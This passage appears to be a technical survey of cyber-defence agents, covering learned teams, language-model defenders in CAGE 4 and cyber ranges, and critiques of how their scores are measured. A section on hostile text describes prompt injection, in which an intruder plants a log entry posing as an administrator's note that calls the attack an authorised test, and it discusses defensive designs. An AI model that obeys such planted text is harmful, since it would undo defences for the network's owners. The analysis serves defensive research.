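The best policy for a single central agent is at least as good as the best policy for a team. A team can still perform better in practice if it learns more easily, or if the central agent's information arrives late or not at all.

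A fair experiment would give the team and the central agent the same alerts, reward, number of actions per step and amount of training. The central agent could use a graph input like KEEP's and choose a separate action for each area. Researchers could start with perfect links, then progressively delay or cut them and record when the team begins to outperform the central agent. They could also disable one member of the team, and then the machine that runs the central agent, to measure how much protection remains in each case.

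## Using language-model agents as defenders

Another way to build a defender, whether it works alone or in a team, is to skip the training. A large language model has already learned from a great deal of text about networks and attacks. A program built around it can turn it into a defending agent by repeating a simple loop:

1. The program collects alerts and log entries and gives them to the model as text, together with a prompt that describes the job.
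2. The model writes out some reasoning and names a tool to use, such as a log search or a command that adds a firewall rule.
3. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text for the next round.
4. In a team, the program also delivers messages from the other agents, which can be ordinary sentences.

The agent's text input has no fixed position for each host, so a new machine only adds a few lines. The model's weights do not change, so the builder needs no reward function to train it. Castro and colleagues also hope that such agents will explain their decisions and will transfer between networks more easily than learned policies.

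With a language-model agent, the builder still has to decide what the agent sees and what it should achieve, but now does so mostly in words.

### The same choices in a prompt

For CAGE 4, Castro and colleagues wrote a wrapper that gives the model six fields: the agent's name, the mission phase, the agent's last action, whether that action succeeded, messages from the other agents, and a list of suspicious activity. The standard vector doesn't include the last action or whether it succeeded. To save tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), they include only the fixed instructions and the current observation in each request, so the model has no memory of earlier alerts.

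The instructions told the model that it was a cybersecurity expert defending a network. They did not mention a game or a reward, because the researchers wanted to see how the model would reason about a realistic incident. The reward came back anyway when they compared prompts by their CAGE 4 scores:

| Model | Instructions only | Examples added | Role added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −4,620 | −4,350 | −4,307 |
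| GPT-4o-mini | −2,888 | −3,219 | −3,810 |
| o1-mini | −3,891 | −3,244 | −3,022 |

They chose the prompt with a role and examples. With GPT-4o-mini, which they then used in their main comparison, this prompt scored the worst of the three, more than 900 points below the plain instructions. The difference may be chance, since each experiment had only two episodes, but the choice of prompt may also have lowered the language-model team's score considerably.

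The description of each tool matters too. When the prompt did not define Remove, the model took it to mean disconnecting the host. The prompt did warn that Restore and BlockTraffic could disrupt users, and the researchers suspect that this warning led the agent to avoid Restore. Such a warning acts as a penalty of unknown size. Designers can use a numerical penalty to calculate how likely a compromise must be before blue should restore a server, but they have to test the effect of a written warning. For example, they can show the model the same server with weaker and stronger evidence of compromise and note when it chooses Restore.

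### Scores, speed and cost in CAGE 4

Castro and colleagues tested teams of five language-model agents and teams of five KEEP agents against several attackers. Averaged over the attackers, the KEEP teams scored −493 and the GPT-4o-mini teams −2,547. The comparison favours KEEP, which had trained on this reward, while the language model had no information about it. Still, against the attacker that concentrates on Impact, the language-model team did worse than no defenders at all. The researchers object that the reward ignores how much access the attacker has gained, but this attacker mainly aims to stop services, which is the harm the reward does measure.

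They also put one language-model agent in charge of headquarters and left the other four positions to KEEP. o3-mini performed best in this role, and the researchers grouped the reasons it gave for 499 decisions. In 202 cases it saw nothing suspicious and placed decoys or analysed hosts as a precaution. Another 194 concerned actions that had failed or were still in progress. The prompt did not offer Sleep, so the agent had to name an action even while busy. The simulator drops orders to a busy agent. This omission from the prompt may explain much of that activity.

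An experiment took 45 seconds with five KEEP agents, not counting training, and 4,705 seconds with five GPT-4o-mini agents, about 104 times as long. If the longer time covers both 500-step episodes, each decision took just under a second. That is easily fast enough for a live defence, but it makes language-model defenders hard to test thoroughly. At that rate, the 1,000 episodes that Bates and colleagues ran to test each of their agents would take 27 days. The study comparing KEEP and GPT-4o-mini agents gives no price per episode, and OpenAI contributed the credits for its models.

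All of these models date from 2025 or earlier and are several generations old. No CAGE 4 test of newer models seems to have been published, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do. Later experiments used stronger models on other networks.

### Attack-and-defence contests

In an attack-and-defence contest, two teams receive identical machines with security flaws. Each team tries to repair its own machine while breaking into the other team's. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 such contests of 15 minutes each on Hack The Box, a training platform. Every team had one attacking and one defending agent, both based on Claude Sonnet 4. The defender had full administrative access to its machine, while the attacker started with only its target's address.

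The 23 contests gave 46 results for each role. The last column gives the probability of seeing at least this large a difference from the attackers' success rate if the true rates were equal.

| Outcome | Cases out of 46 | Share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained initial access | 13 | 28.3% | |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 0.019 |
| Defender also kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% | 0.81 |
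| Defender also had no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% | 0.21 |

The figure of 54.3 per cent is the share of defenders that patched at least one flaw, not the share of flaws that the agents patched. Hack The Box does not publish a list of each machine's flaws, so the number left unpatched is unknown.

The defenders' lead disappears once they also have to keep services running. More than half of those that patched a flaw lost points for availability, often because they had changed unrelated settings. The data are too few to show the near-parity that Balassone and colleagues describe under the stricter definitions. Under the strictest, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 4-point advantage for defenders to a 30-point advantage for attackers.

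Their match-by-match results give a more direct check on patching, and they show no benefit. Attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines whose defender had patched something, and into 5 of the 21 others. This does not show that patches are useless, because some may have come after the break-in, and an obvious flaw is easier for both sides to find. It does show that the number of defenders who patched a flaw is a poor measure of how many machines were safe.

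People also had to intervene when agents got stuck or lost focus, so the teams were not fully autonomous. The 23 contests cost $194 in model fees, or about $4 per team for 15 minutes of attack and defence.

Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent framework they tested. A later paper from the company, *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), cites the contests as evidence that defending agents patch more successfully than attackers attack, but omits the condition about availability. By contrast, *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), which used the same framework for contests on ten machines, reports success rates of 20 to 40 per cent, with defence weaker than attack.

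### Stronger models on larger networks

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave both attackers and defenders a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. They used cyber ranges, practice networks of virtual machines running real software. In the first experiments, an attacker had an hour to collect secret files, called flags, from a network of 6 or 30 hosts.

| Defence | Flags taken, 6 hosts | Cost | Flags taken, 30 hosts | Cost |
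|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | – | 20 of 30 | – |
| One agent guarding one host | 4 | $10.39 | 18 to 21 | about $2 |
| One agent on every host | 0 | $11 | 0 | $63 |
| One agent managing all hosts | 0 | $2.81 | 0 | $1.31 |

On the larger network, the agents behind both perfect scores had blocked incoming connections by default on every machine, which left every server unreachable. The attacker could take no flags, but ordinary users presumably could not work either. The measure counts only the flags that the attacker failed to take, not the effect on users. An agent that guarded a single database also scored 33 per cent for defence success, although the attacker took the same 20 flags with no defender present.

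Unlike the studies of learned defenders, these experiments compare a team with a central agent. Thirty separate agents cost 48 times as much as one central agent and achieved the same result. However, the central agent had perfect connections to every host. The task was also mostly to lock down machines before the attacker reached them, which a prepared script could probably do more cheaply than either the team or the central agent.

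The next tests used two commercial ranges, where the defender had a 30-minute head start, full documentation of the network and all the administrative passwords. On the first, an enterprise network, the attacker had taken 11 of 13 hosts in about four hours with no defender present. Against the Opus defender it took 6 hosts in about twelve hours, but it still gained control of the central accounts. The defender had changed the important passwords, but the monitoring system still had its factory password and had logged the commands used to make the changes. The attacker logged in and read the new passwords in the logs.

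On the second range, which modelled a healthcare provider and a government agency, the attacker took no hosts. Opus, the defender, detected the attack in 32 minutes and contained it after 48. The attacker also took nothing when the defender was alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, even though alias2-mini put firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute this mainly to strong passwords and login limits that were already in place. The same protections may have helped Opus.

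On the enterprise network, the smaller model detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, while Opus took two hours. But the smaller model never changed the passwords, and it later locked itself out of its own machine by disabling password logins before installing a key. The attacker took 11 hosts, as many as with no defender. In these runs, the smaller model detected the attacker sooner but defended the network less well than Opus, though each setup was run only once.

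### Detection scores and defences that someone tested

Some multi-agent designs divide the work by role instead of by zone. *MALCDF* (Bhardwaj, Godika and Loonker, 2025) uses four agents, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. One classifies each event, one adds information about known threats, one proposes a response, and one writes a report. The agents exchange encrypted messages in a shared vocabulary, so that they all describe the same behaviour in the same terms.

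Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the system on 50 network records, of which 17 were attacks. It labelled 45 correctly, or 90 per cent, while a conventional classifier labelled 40 correctly and a single language model 39. With so few records, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the four agents' accuracy is about 79 to 96 per cent, which includes the conventional classifier's 80 per cent. The paper also gives the single model a false-alarm rate of 10.8 per cent, which is impossible with 33 harmless records, because three mistakes would give 9.1 per cent and four would give 12.1.

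A third of MALCDF's test records were attacks, a far higher share than a defender would normally see. In the earlier example of 10,000 checks with ten real compromises, its false-alarm rate of 9.1 per cent would produce about 900 false alarms and at most ten real ones. At its average of 6.8 seconds per event, processing all 10,000 checks one at a time would take about 19 hours. One agent proposes containment, but the evaluation scored only the labels and did not test whether a proposed response would have stopped an attack.

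COHORT does test its responses. Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026), in *COHORT*, start from a record of an attack and ask language-model agents to change the network so that the same attack fails. A suggester proposes a defence, an implementer turns it into device commands, and a critic checks the commands and can send them back. The agents work on an emulated network, which runs the real software of firewalls, switches and routers on virtual machines. The system then repeats the attack and calculates

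effect = share of attack steps that succeeded before − share that succeeded after

A change succeeds if the effect is above zero and connections to a machine on the local network and to a website still work. The experiments covered four attacks on three networks, with 1,782 attempted changes in total. All agents used GPT-5.4 mini.

| Design | Changes that succeeded | Changes that kept both connections | Runs with at least one success |
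|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for all three roles | 10.7% | 92.0% | 78% |
| Separate roles, no revision | 38.6% | 94.3% | 95% |
| Separate roles, with revisions | 46.7% | 88.0% | 98% |

Separating the roles produced most of the gain. The critic's feedback added another 8 points but also led to more aggressive changes, which cut a connection more often.

This is much better evidence of defence than a detection score, but the definition of success is still easy to meet. If an attack completes eight of its ten steps before a change and seven afterwards, the change counts as a success even if the attacker still steals the data. When the researchers combined successful changes, the reduction in attack steps levelled off at 52 per cent after about four changes. The two connection tests also measure only a narrow part of what users need, because a payroll system could fail while both tests pass.

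Frydman and colleagues also had to rule out some shortcuts. A defence gets no credit for cutting the channel through which the test system controls the attacker, and the prompt forbids simply blocking the addresses seen in the attack. The attacker follows a fixed script, so it cannot look for a way round the new defence. COHORT therefore helps prepare a network against a known attack, but people still have to decide whether to apply its changes to the real network.

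### Hostile text, errors and delay

Language models receive both instructions and evidence as text, which gives an intruder a new way to influence them. An intruder supplies some of the text in a log, such as file names or the user names in failed logins, and could choose a user name that looks like an administrator's note saying the activity is an authorised test. This is a form of prompt injection, in which text that should serve only as evidence changes what the model does. A policy that takes a fixed vector as input can also receive false information about a host, but the vector has no place for such a note.

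Bhardwaj and colleagues mention prompt injection as a risk but do not test it, and Frydman and colleagues exclude attacks on their own system. The CAGE 4 study could hardly have revealed this risk, since the red agents do not write free text in the simulator. Encrypting messages between agents does not solve prompt injection, because an agent misled by a forged log entry will encrypt its mistaken summary and send it to the others as a genuine message. A safer design would let one model with no tool access read the raw logs and pass on only a few fixed fields, such as a host and an alert type. This gives up some of the flexibility that made language models attractive, and the builder must again choose an observation space.

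Models also invent findings when no attacker has misled them. Castro and colleagues' agents sometimes attributed a message to the wrong sender or changed the meaning of an action. In a team, one such mistake can lead another agent to act on a healthy network. If four agents each depend on the previous one's answer and each is right 95 per cent of the time, the chain is right only 81 per cent of the time.

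A second agent can check the first, but the two may make the same mistake if they use the same model. COHORT's critic can find errors in the commands, but only repeating the attack shows when a correct rule is in the wrong place. Where possible, checks should rely on direct evidence, such as a fresh query to the host or a test of the connection, rather than another model's opinion.

How much delay matters depends on the task. A second per decision matters little, but the Opus defender needed 48 minutes for containment. In that time, an attack that doubles its number of compromised hosts every ten minutes would spread from one host to about 28.

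### Fast policies with slower models

A hybrid can leave urgent responses to a fast trained policy and use a language model for work that can wait. Castro and colleagues' mixed team is the simplest version, but its language model still has to choose an action at every step. Martinez and colleagues use a language model only in training, so it causes no delay during an attack. With their settings, it is used about a dozen times in 300,000 training steps.

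Jamshidi, Shahabi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense*, keep the language models involved after training. Their network connects many small devices through switches, and one central controller installs the switches' rules. A separate PPO policy at each switch decides quickly whether to block or slow traffic. Every block creates work for the controller, whose backlog d changes as follows:

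d(t + 1) = max(0, d(t) + Σ ρᵢ(t) − μ)

Here ρᵢ is the number of requests from switch i, and μ is the number the controller can handle in one step. Suppose ten switches each send 12 requests per step and the controller can handle 100. The backlog then grows by 20 per step. After 50 steps, a new block waits behind 1,000 requests, which take the controller ten steps to clear. The switches can therefore delay the team's defence even if each one makes a sensible decision.

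The language models review summaries of past behaviour and propose changes to shared rules, such as forbidding certain actions when the backlog is high. The switches never wait for the models' responses. One model diagnoses failures, another writes the change, a third designs stress tests and a fourth decides whether to approve it. If the new rule fails the tests, the old one remains in force, so a model's mistake can affect the network only if the tests fail to catch it.

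Jamshidi and colleagues report that severe overload fell from 11.6 to 2.3 per cent of episodes without any retraining of the switch policies. The language models can also propose new reward priorities, but these can hardly change a policy that has stopped learning, so the improvement presumably came from the limits on actions. The figures do not show whether finding these limits required a language model. An engineer who understood the backlog might have written the same rule; in H-MARL, the hand-written master rule did better than the learned one.

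A hybrid also needs a rule for when the fast policy and the language model disagree. For example, the policy might isolate a server and the model might later conclude that the alert was false. Letting the model reconnect the server would shorten unnecessary outages, but an intruder who can plant text in the logs could then use the model to undo the defence. One compromise is to let the model tighten restrictions by itself but require a separate check before it lifts one, although an intruder could then use false evidence to cause an outage.

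## Testing the team and reading its score

The builder of a team has to test how well it defends, whether it consists of learned policies, language models or a mixture. The result depends heavily on the attackers in the test, because a learned policy tends to fit the attackers it trained against.

### Attackers the policy has not met

Foley, Highnam and colleagues built their winning entry in the first CAGE challenge from two policies and a controller. They trained one policy only against the direct attacker, which knows the network's layout in advance, and the other only against the exploring attacker, which does not. At each step, the controller chooses which policy acts.

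| Defender | Direct attacker | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for the direct attacker | −10.80 | −61.05 |
| Policy for the exploring attacker | −38.52 | −7.06 |
| Controller | −11.01 | −5.84 |
| Right policy every time | −10.70 | −6.12 |
| Random choice of policy | −41.68 | −33.52 |

Each policy lost more than five times as much against the attacker it had not trained on. The controller did about as well as a version that always used the right policy, so it could evidently tell the attackers apart. But both had appeared in its training, so the test does not show how it would handle a third. The similar defender that won CAGE 2 chose the wrong policy when KEEP's designers made its attackers pause at random.

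Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, tested their six CAGE 2 entries against an attacker that none of the entries had faced. They modified the exploring attacker, which never returns to a host it has exploited, so that it can pick any host it knows about. The modified attacker wastes turns on hosts it already holds, but it also retakes hosts that blue has cleaned. The table shows average scores over 100 steps for three of the entries and two simple baselines.

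| Defender | Exploring attacker | Modified attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | −972.4 | −794.0 |
| Fixed rule that only restores | −192.6 | −175.2 |
| Combination of many PPO policies | −19.5 | −26.8 |
| Single tuned PPO policy | −22.8 | −37.5 |
| Two-level policy (action, then target) | −57.9 | −42.1 |

The modified attacker does less damage than the original to an undefended network, but five of the six learned defenders lost more to it. The exception was the two-level policy, which remained the weakest of the six. The losses changed little in absolute terms, and every learned defender still did far better than the fixed rule. However, Wolk and colleagues point out that they barely altered the attacker, so a much more effective, untested strategy may exist.

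They also trained a defender that received perfect alerts and always knew which attacker it faced. It scored a total of −54.7 across the contest's settings, compared with −57.1 for the combination of policies, which came second in the contest, so the extra information helped surprisingly little. The ordinary defenders may have learned the attackers' routines and hardly needed the alerts. However, the better-informed defender used mostly default training settings and might have improved with tuning.

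Small changes to the network did more harm. When the researchers swapped two servers, the combination of policies fell from −57 to −172, partly because its decoys no longer suited the servers' operating systems. In another test, they swapped four user machines and changed the attack paths. The single tuned policy rose from fifth of six on the original network to first, with −95, while the combination scored −166. Policies can therefore rank very differently on two networks that look almost the same.

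### Training against an attacker that also learns

One remedy is to let red learn too. In self-play, both sides start with random policies, play many games against each other and update their policies from the results. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, blue's aim is the policy with the best worst case:

π_B* = argmax over π_B of [ min over π_R of J(π_B, π_R) ]

Here J is blue's expected return when blue follows π_B and red follows π_R.

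Suppose red can attack a web server or a mail server, and blue can guard only one of them. If red attacks the unguarded server, blue loses 3 points for the web server or 1 for the mail server. If blue always guards the web server, red learns to attack the mail server. Blue then learns to guard the mail server, red goes back to the web server, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. Blue does better by choosing at random. If it guards the web server with probability q, it loses an average of 3(1 − q) when red attacks the web server and q when red attacks the mail server. These are equal when q is 3/4, so blue then loses 0.75 on average whatever red does. The best fixed choice, always guarding the web server, loses 1 once red has learned it.

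*Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play* (Hammar and Stadler, 2020) tests self-play on a network with three defended components, one of which is red's target. Each component has a defence value from 0 to 9 against each of four types of attack, and a separate detection value. In each round, red either scans a component or adds a point to one type of attack on it, and blue raises one defence or detection value. Red takes a component when its points for one type of attack exceed the component's defence value against that type. If an attack fails, the probability that blue detects it is one tenth of the component's detection value. The game ends when red takes the target or blue detects red.

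A predictable red is easy to stop because blue can cancel red's attack point by point if it can predict the type of attack. Against an opponent with a fixed strategy, the learning side settled on a nearly fixed strategy too. When both sides learned, the policies that stabilised chose at random among several actions, as in the web server example.

The attacker and defender policies often did not settle. On two starting networks with strong defences, self-play became stable after about 1,000 rounds of training. On a third, where every component was weak, the attacker's win rate swung more and more widely. This happened even though Hammar and Stadler drew opponents from a pool of earlier policies to stop each side from fitting only the other's latest version. Nobody has proved that self-play must converge. A designer who stops training at an arbitrary moment may get a blue team that can beat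 only the most recent red team.

The designer can check for this by freezing the blue team and training a new red against it. If the new red does much better than the old one, the team has a weakness that self-play missed. If it does not, a stronger red may still exist.

The game is also much easier for blue than a real defence would be. Blue wins the moment it detects red, so it never has to remove an intruder, and it is not penalised for disrupting users. Self-play can discover only attacks that the simulator's list of actions allows.

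Hammar and Stadler's later *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (2022) simplifies the defender's choice by treating defence as an optimal stopping problem, in which the main decision is when to act. According to Wolk and colleagues, this allows a game-theoretic solution that is more robust against attackers who adapt. However, the simplification gives blue less choice about how to respond.

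For larger networks, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a 2023 method by the same two researchers that splits the game into smaller ones and solves them in parallel. It is a form of fictitious play, in which each side trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour. A sudden change by the opponent moves that average only slightly, which should reduce the chasing. A team of five learning defenders would complicate training, since each agent would have to adapt to red and to four changing teammates.

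### A more damaging attacker in CAGE 4

Rice and colleagues' audit of CAGE 4 is the most thorough test of published defending teams. They ran the two learned defenders with released code, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, and recorded what the simulator did at every step. Their runs closely reproduced the published results, with average scores of −191.3 for KEEP (published as −193.7) and −131.3 for H-MARL Expert (published as −129.5).

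They then wrote an attacker called Wrecker, which has the same actions as the standard one but uses them differently. Once the standard attacker has root on a machine in a zone it has not yet scanned, it spends half its turns looking for more machines. Wrecker spends 5 per cent of its turns on this search, 55 per cent on Impact and 40 per cent on degrading services. It also takes over machines faster and is more likely to return to those it already controls.

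KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 against Wrecker, and H-MARL Expert's fell from −136 to −843. H-MARL Expert had lost only 173 points when its designers tested it against the Impact-focused attacker, so that test was much less demanding than its name suggests.

Some of the extra loss would occur with any defender, because Wrecker does more harm with each machine it takes. But a hand-written defender that could see exactly which machines red held lost only 275 points to Wrecker, mostly by restoring them. Much of the damage was therefore avoidable, at least with perfect information.

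Further training against the new attacker, Wrecker, helped only a little. Rice and colleagues continued KEEP's training against it three times, with different random seeds. The gains were 72, 109 and 26 points, but losses still exceeded 1,000. Against a milder version of Wrecker, two of the three resulting policies did worse than the original.

An easier attacker can inflate a defender's score just as much. The audit also tested KEEP against eight attackers from another research group, and KEEP scored better against seven of them than against the standard attacker. Its best average was −99.

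### Orders that disappear

CybORG drops orders to busy agents, as mentioned earlier, and Rice and colleagues found that a dropped Restore still costs the team a point.

Suppose a blue agent starts to restore machine A at step 10. The action takes five steps, so it finishes at step 14. At step 11, the agent orders a Restore of machine B:

1. The simulator finds that the Restore of A is still running and discards the new order without an error.
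2. It enters a Sleep for the agent in its record of actions.
3. It calculates the reward for what happened on the network, then subtracts a point because someone ordered a Restore.
4. It returns an observation. The raw version contains a marker that the agent's action is in progress, but the standard vector omits it.

If the agent repeats the order until the simulator accepts it, the team loses six points for two Restores.

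| Step | Order | Result | Points lost for Restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Restore A | Starts | 1 |
| 11 to 14 | Restore B, at every step | Simulator drops all four orders | 4 |
| 15 | Restore B | Starts | 1 |

An agent that waited until step 15 would have the same effect on the network but lose only two points. The simulator's maintainers say dropping the orders is intended.

KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem because their programs read the busy marker from the raw observation. Rice and colleagues switched this check off in the finished policies to measure how much it helped.

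| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the check | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Score without the check | −286.90 | −282.41 |
| Points lost per episode | 99.58 | 145.98 |
| Extra Restores ordered | 103.45 | 145.98 |

The extra Restore charges explain KEEP's entire loss, within the uncertainty of the test. H-MARL Expert carried out the same actions with and without the check in all 100 episodes, so its loss of 146 points reflects no difference in how it defended the network. H-MARL Expert leads KEEP by 51 points with the check and by 4 without it.

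Even for a defender that waits its turn, Restore penalties make up much of the score. KEEP orders about 77 Restores per episode, and the penalties account for 41.4 per cent of its loss. H-MARL Expert orders about 37, which account for 27.3 per cent. Without these penalties, the two defenders would lose about 110 and 99 points in the same episodes. A note in the code describes the penalty as a flat one for downtime, but blue already loses points when users cannot work on a machine that is out of service, so the reward may count some downtime twice.

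The dropped orders also misled the auditors into concluding that H-MARL was harder to direct. As a stand-in for a human supervisor, they had built a rule that ordered extra Restores based on the true state of the network. At first the rule sent orders whether or not the agent was busy. Against Wrecker, it won back 49 per cent of KEEP's extra loss but only 14 per cent of H-MARL Expert's. H-MARL's agents were busy more often, and only 36 per cent of the orders to them took effect. When the rule waited until agents were idle, it won back 67 per cent of the extra loss for KEEP and 59 per cent for H-MARL Expert.

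### Busy steps in training

The busy check also affects what an agent learns. KEEP's training program skips the steps when an agent is busy, adds up the rewards from those steps and credits them to the agent's next decision. So if users lose work while an agent is restoring a server, the penalty counts against whatever the agent does next.

The standard method credits these rewards to the decision that started the action. For an action that takes d steps, the training target is

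r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵈ⁻¹r_d + γᵈV(s′)

where r₁ to r_d are the rewards during the action and V(s′) is the expected return from the state in which it ends.

Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch with and without the check, in four pairs of runs, and tested all the trained agents with the check on. After 100 updates, the agents trained without it scored much better (−998 against −2,211), but after 400 they scored worse (−708 against −458). The order reversed in all four pairs. The experiment does not show why, because removing the check changes both how rewards are credited and the number of decisions in each episode. Nobody has yet tried the standard method with KEEP.

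### How much of a score is chance

A test on the same 100 networks can give a different score each time, because KEEP's policy draws each action at random according to the probabilities it assigns. The organisers' test script fixes the random numbers that generate the networks but not the ones the policy uses.

To separate the two sources of variation, Rice and colleagues ran KEEP on the same 100 networks with four different sets of draws. The standard deviation was 59.39 points between runs on the same network and 21.03 points between networks. The policy's draws therefore account for

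59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) = 88.9 per cent

of the variation in single episodes. This includes knock-on effects, since a different action by blue changes what red and the users do next. The estimate is also less exact than it looks. A few episodes varied enormously, and without the five most variable ones the share is 72 per cent.

With these figures, an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 8.9, so a gap of less than 17 or 18 points could easily be chance. The top two entries in the CAGE 4 competition were 4.65 points apart. Telling them apart reliably would take roughly 1,400 episodes each, if their scores vary as much as KEEP's. Testing both entries on the same networks would help only a little, because the networks cause little of the variation.

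Always choosing the policy's most probable action would remove the random draws, but KEEP then scores −552. Researchers who publish a score therefore need to state how the policy chose its actions.

Scores also vary by chance from one training run to the next. KEEP's released training program gives all 25 of its simulated networks the same seed and learns from only five of every 25 episodes it generates. The auditors repaired the seeding and trained three new copies of KEEP for 2,000 updates each. The copies scored −317, −219 and −190. One matched the released policy, but the spread of 127 points is far larger than most differences between published systems, so a good score for one trained policy is weak evidence that the same method will produce another good policy.

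### Whether a Restore hit the right machine

Some papers also report a defender's recovery precision, the share of its recovery actions that were correct. This figure depends on what counts as correct. Rice and colleagues scored the same KEEP Restores in two ways. They found that 45.6 per cent were correct if red had to have actually been on the machine just before the Restore finished, and 71.6 per cent if something in the agent's observations only had to have pointed to the machine since its last recovery.

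If a machine raises a false alert at step 20 and the agent restores it at step 200, the Restore is correct judged by the evidence but wrong judged by the machine's true state. If red enters a machine without raising an alert and the agent happens to restore it, the Restore is wrong by the evidence but correct by the true state.

A Restore can be judged against the true state, which shows whether it removed an intruder, or against the evidence the agent had. Using the evidence is fairer to the agent, because a reasonable decision can still be wrong. However, old alerts count as evidence until someone recovers the machine, so a slow defender builds up a long list of suspected machines and almost any Restore it makes will count as justified. In one set of runs, 38 per cent of the defended machines were under suspicion at any time, and red was on only 28 per cent of those. A better measure of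 the agent's judgement would use the probability of a compromise given everything the agent had seen, but calculating that probability is impractical for large networks.

The timing of the check also matters. The auditors first checked the true state after each Restore had finished, when red was already gone, so almost every successful Restore counted as a mistake.

Precision also doesn't measure how many orders the agent sends. The auditors let their supervising rule order Restores without limit against the standard attacker. Judged by the true state, 65 per cent of the resulting Restores were correct, well above KEEP's figure, but the score was −520. When the rule waited until agents were idle before sending orders, the actions on the network were exactly the same and the score was −193.

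### What the audit leaves open

The audit is a preprint about one benchmark and two defenders. The faults with busy agents cannot affect CAGE 2, where every action takes a single step, and may not exist in other simulators. The auditors did not run an agent that relies only on the standard vector, so the 99.58 points measure the value of KEEP's check, not how much such an agent would lose. They designed Wrecker by hand, and it represents one possible attacker rather than a typical one. They have released their code and recordings, so others can check the numbers.

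### Judging a reported score

Suppose a new paper reports −170 in CAGE 4 and claims an improvement on KEEP's −194. A reader could check the claim as follows.

1. Find out exactly which versions the authors compared. The audit covered five published tables of CAGE 4 results, and none gave enough detail to make its scores comparable. One system, HC-MARL, used seven defending agents where the challenge has five, and its authors compared it with the weaker version of H-MARL. The organisers' script also adds up the rewards that each entry's own code returns, so a change to that code can change the score.

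2. Look for the number of episodes, the number of different networks and the seeds for both the networks and the policy. With 100 episodes each and KEEP's level of variation, a gap of 24 points is about 2.7 standard errors, so the new policy probably did better in this test. To show that the new method is better, the authors would also have to train it several times.

3. Check which attackers the team faced. It should meet the standard attacker, a more damaging one such as Wrecker, and at least one that had no part in its training. The strongest test is a new red agent that trains against the finished team.

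4. Break the score into its parts. If the new team ordered 24 fewer Restores and was otherwise no different, the Restore charge would explain the whole improvement. A precision figure is useful only if the authors say what counted as correct and how many recoveries there were. It also helps to count compromised machines directly, as the ground truth score does.

5. Ask about the worst episodes. If none of 100 episodes ends in disaster, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A disaster that happens once in 1,000 episodes would be absent from nine out of ten such tests. The authors can look for rare failures more efficiently by starting some episodes in dangerous situations, such as with red already on a critical server.

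6. Measure the service that users received. KEEP's 77 Restores per episode take machines out of service for about 385 machine-steps. On an average network of 70 defended machines, that is about 1 per cent of their total time. This may be acceptable if the Restores are spread across laptops, but if a quarter of them fell on one server, it would be unavailable for almost a fifth of the episode.

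## Moving the team from a simulator to a live network

A team that passes all these checks has shown only that it can defend a simulated network. Researchers use the term "sim-to-real gap" for the difference between the task an agent learned in simulation and the real network it must defend.

### Two sources of the gap

Hicks and colleagues divide this gap into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network, users and attackers and the real ones. The modelling gap comes from how the designer turns a network into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. The failures in the table are invented examples.

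| Component | Part of the gap | How it might fail on a live network |
|---|---|---|
| Network and hosts | Virtualisation | A simulated server restarts at once, but the real one needs a technician |
| Users and attackers | Virtualisation | Simulated users never run backups at night, so the team treats a real backup as an intrusion |
| Observations | Modelling | The agent learned from a list of compromised hosts that no sensor provides |
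| Actions | Modelling | Restore is one choice in the simulator but thirty commands on the server, and any of them can fail |
| Timing | Modelling | The agent expects an alert before its next decision, but the alert arrives ten minutes later |
| Rewards | Modelling | The reward ignores the payroll system, so the agent shuts it down on payday |

The remedy for a failure on the live network depends on whether the cause is the simulator or the agents' inputs and reward. Training on the real network, with real users and attackers, would remove the virtualisation gap between simulator and network, but someone would still have to choose the agents' inputs and write their reward. A more realistic simulator cannot help a policy whose input omits the evidence it needs.

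Hicks and colleagues argue that the simulator limits how well an agent can perform on the real network, because the agent cannot learn about behaviour that the simulator never produces. The agent may also learn to depend on the simulator's quirks, such as CAGE 4's independent false alerts.

### Turning continuous activity into steps

In a simulator, the agent acts, the network changes, and the next observation shows the result. On a live network, records of events can arrive late and in the wrong order. Suppose an agent makes a decision every minute:

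1. At 09:00:10, red starts a malicious process on a server. A busy log system delays the alert.
2. At 09:01, the agent starts to restore the server because of an older alert. It finishes at 09:02.
3. At 09:02:30, the delayed alert arrives.
4. At 09:03, the agent observes an alert on a server that it has just cleaned. It concludes that red has returned and restores the server again.

The designer could prevent the second Restore by sorting alerts by event time instead of arrival time. But if the server's clock is two minutes fast, the record is stamped 09:02:10, after the Restore. The designer therefore has to synchronise the clocks, or treat an alert as ambiguous when its time is within the possible clock error of the Restore. Hicks and colleagues' general requirement is that observations, actions and rewards keep their causal order. If the order is wrong during training, the agent also wrongly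 learns that its Restore failed.

The length of a step affects how far ahead the agent plans. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weight of a future penalty halves about every 69 steps. That is 69 minutes if a step lasts a minute, but only 69 seconds if it lasts a second. A designer who makes the agent react faster by shortening its steps therefore also makes it more short-sighted, unless the discount factor changes too. One solution is to discount by elapsed time, giving a reward that is t seconds away the weight

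γ^(t/Δ)

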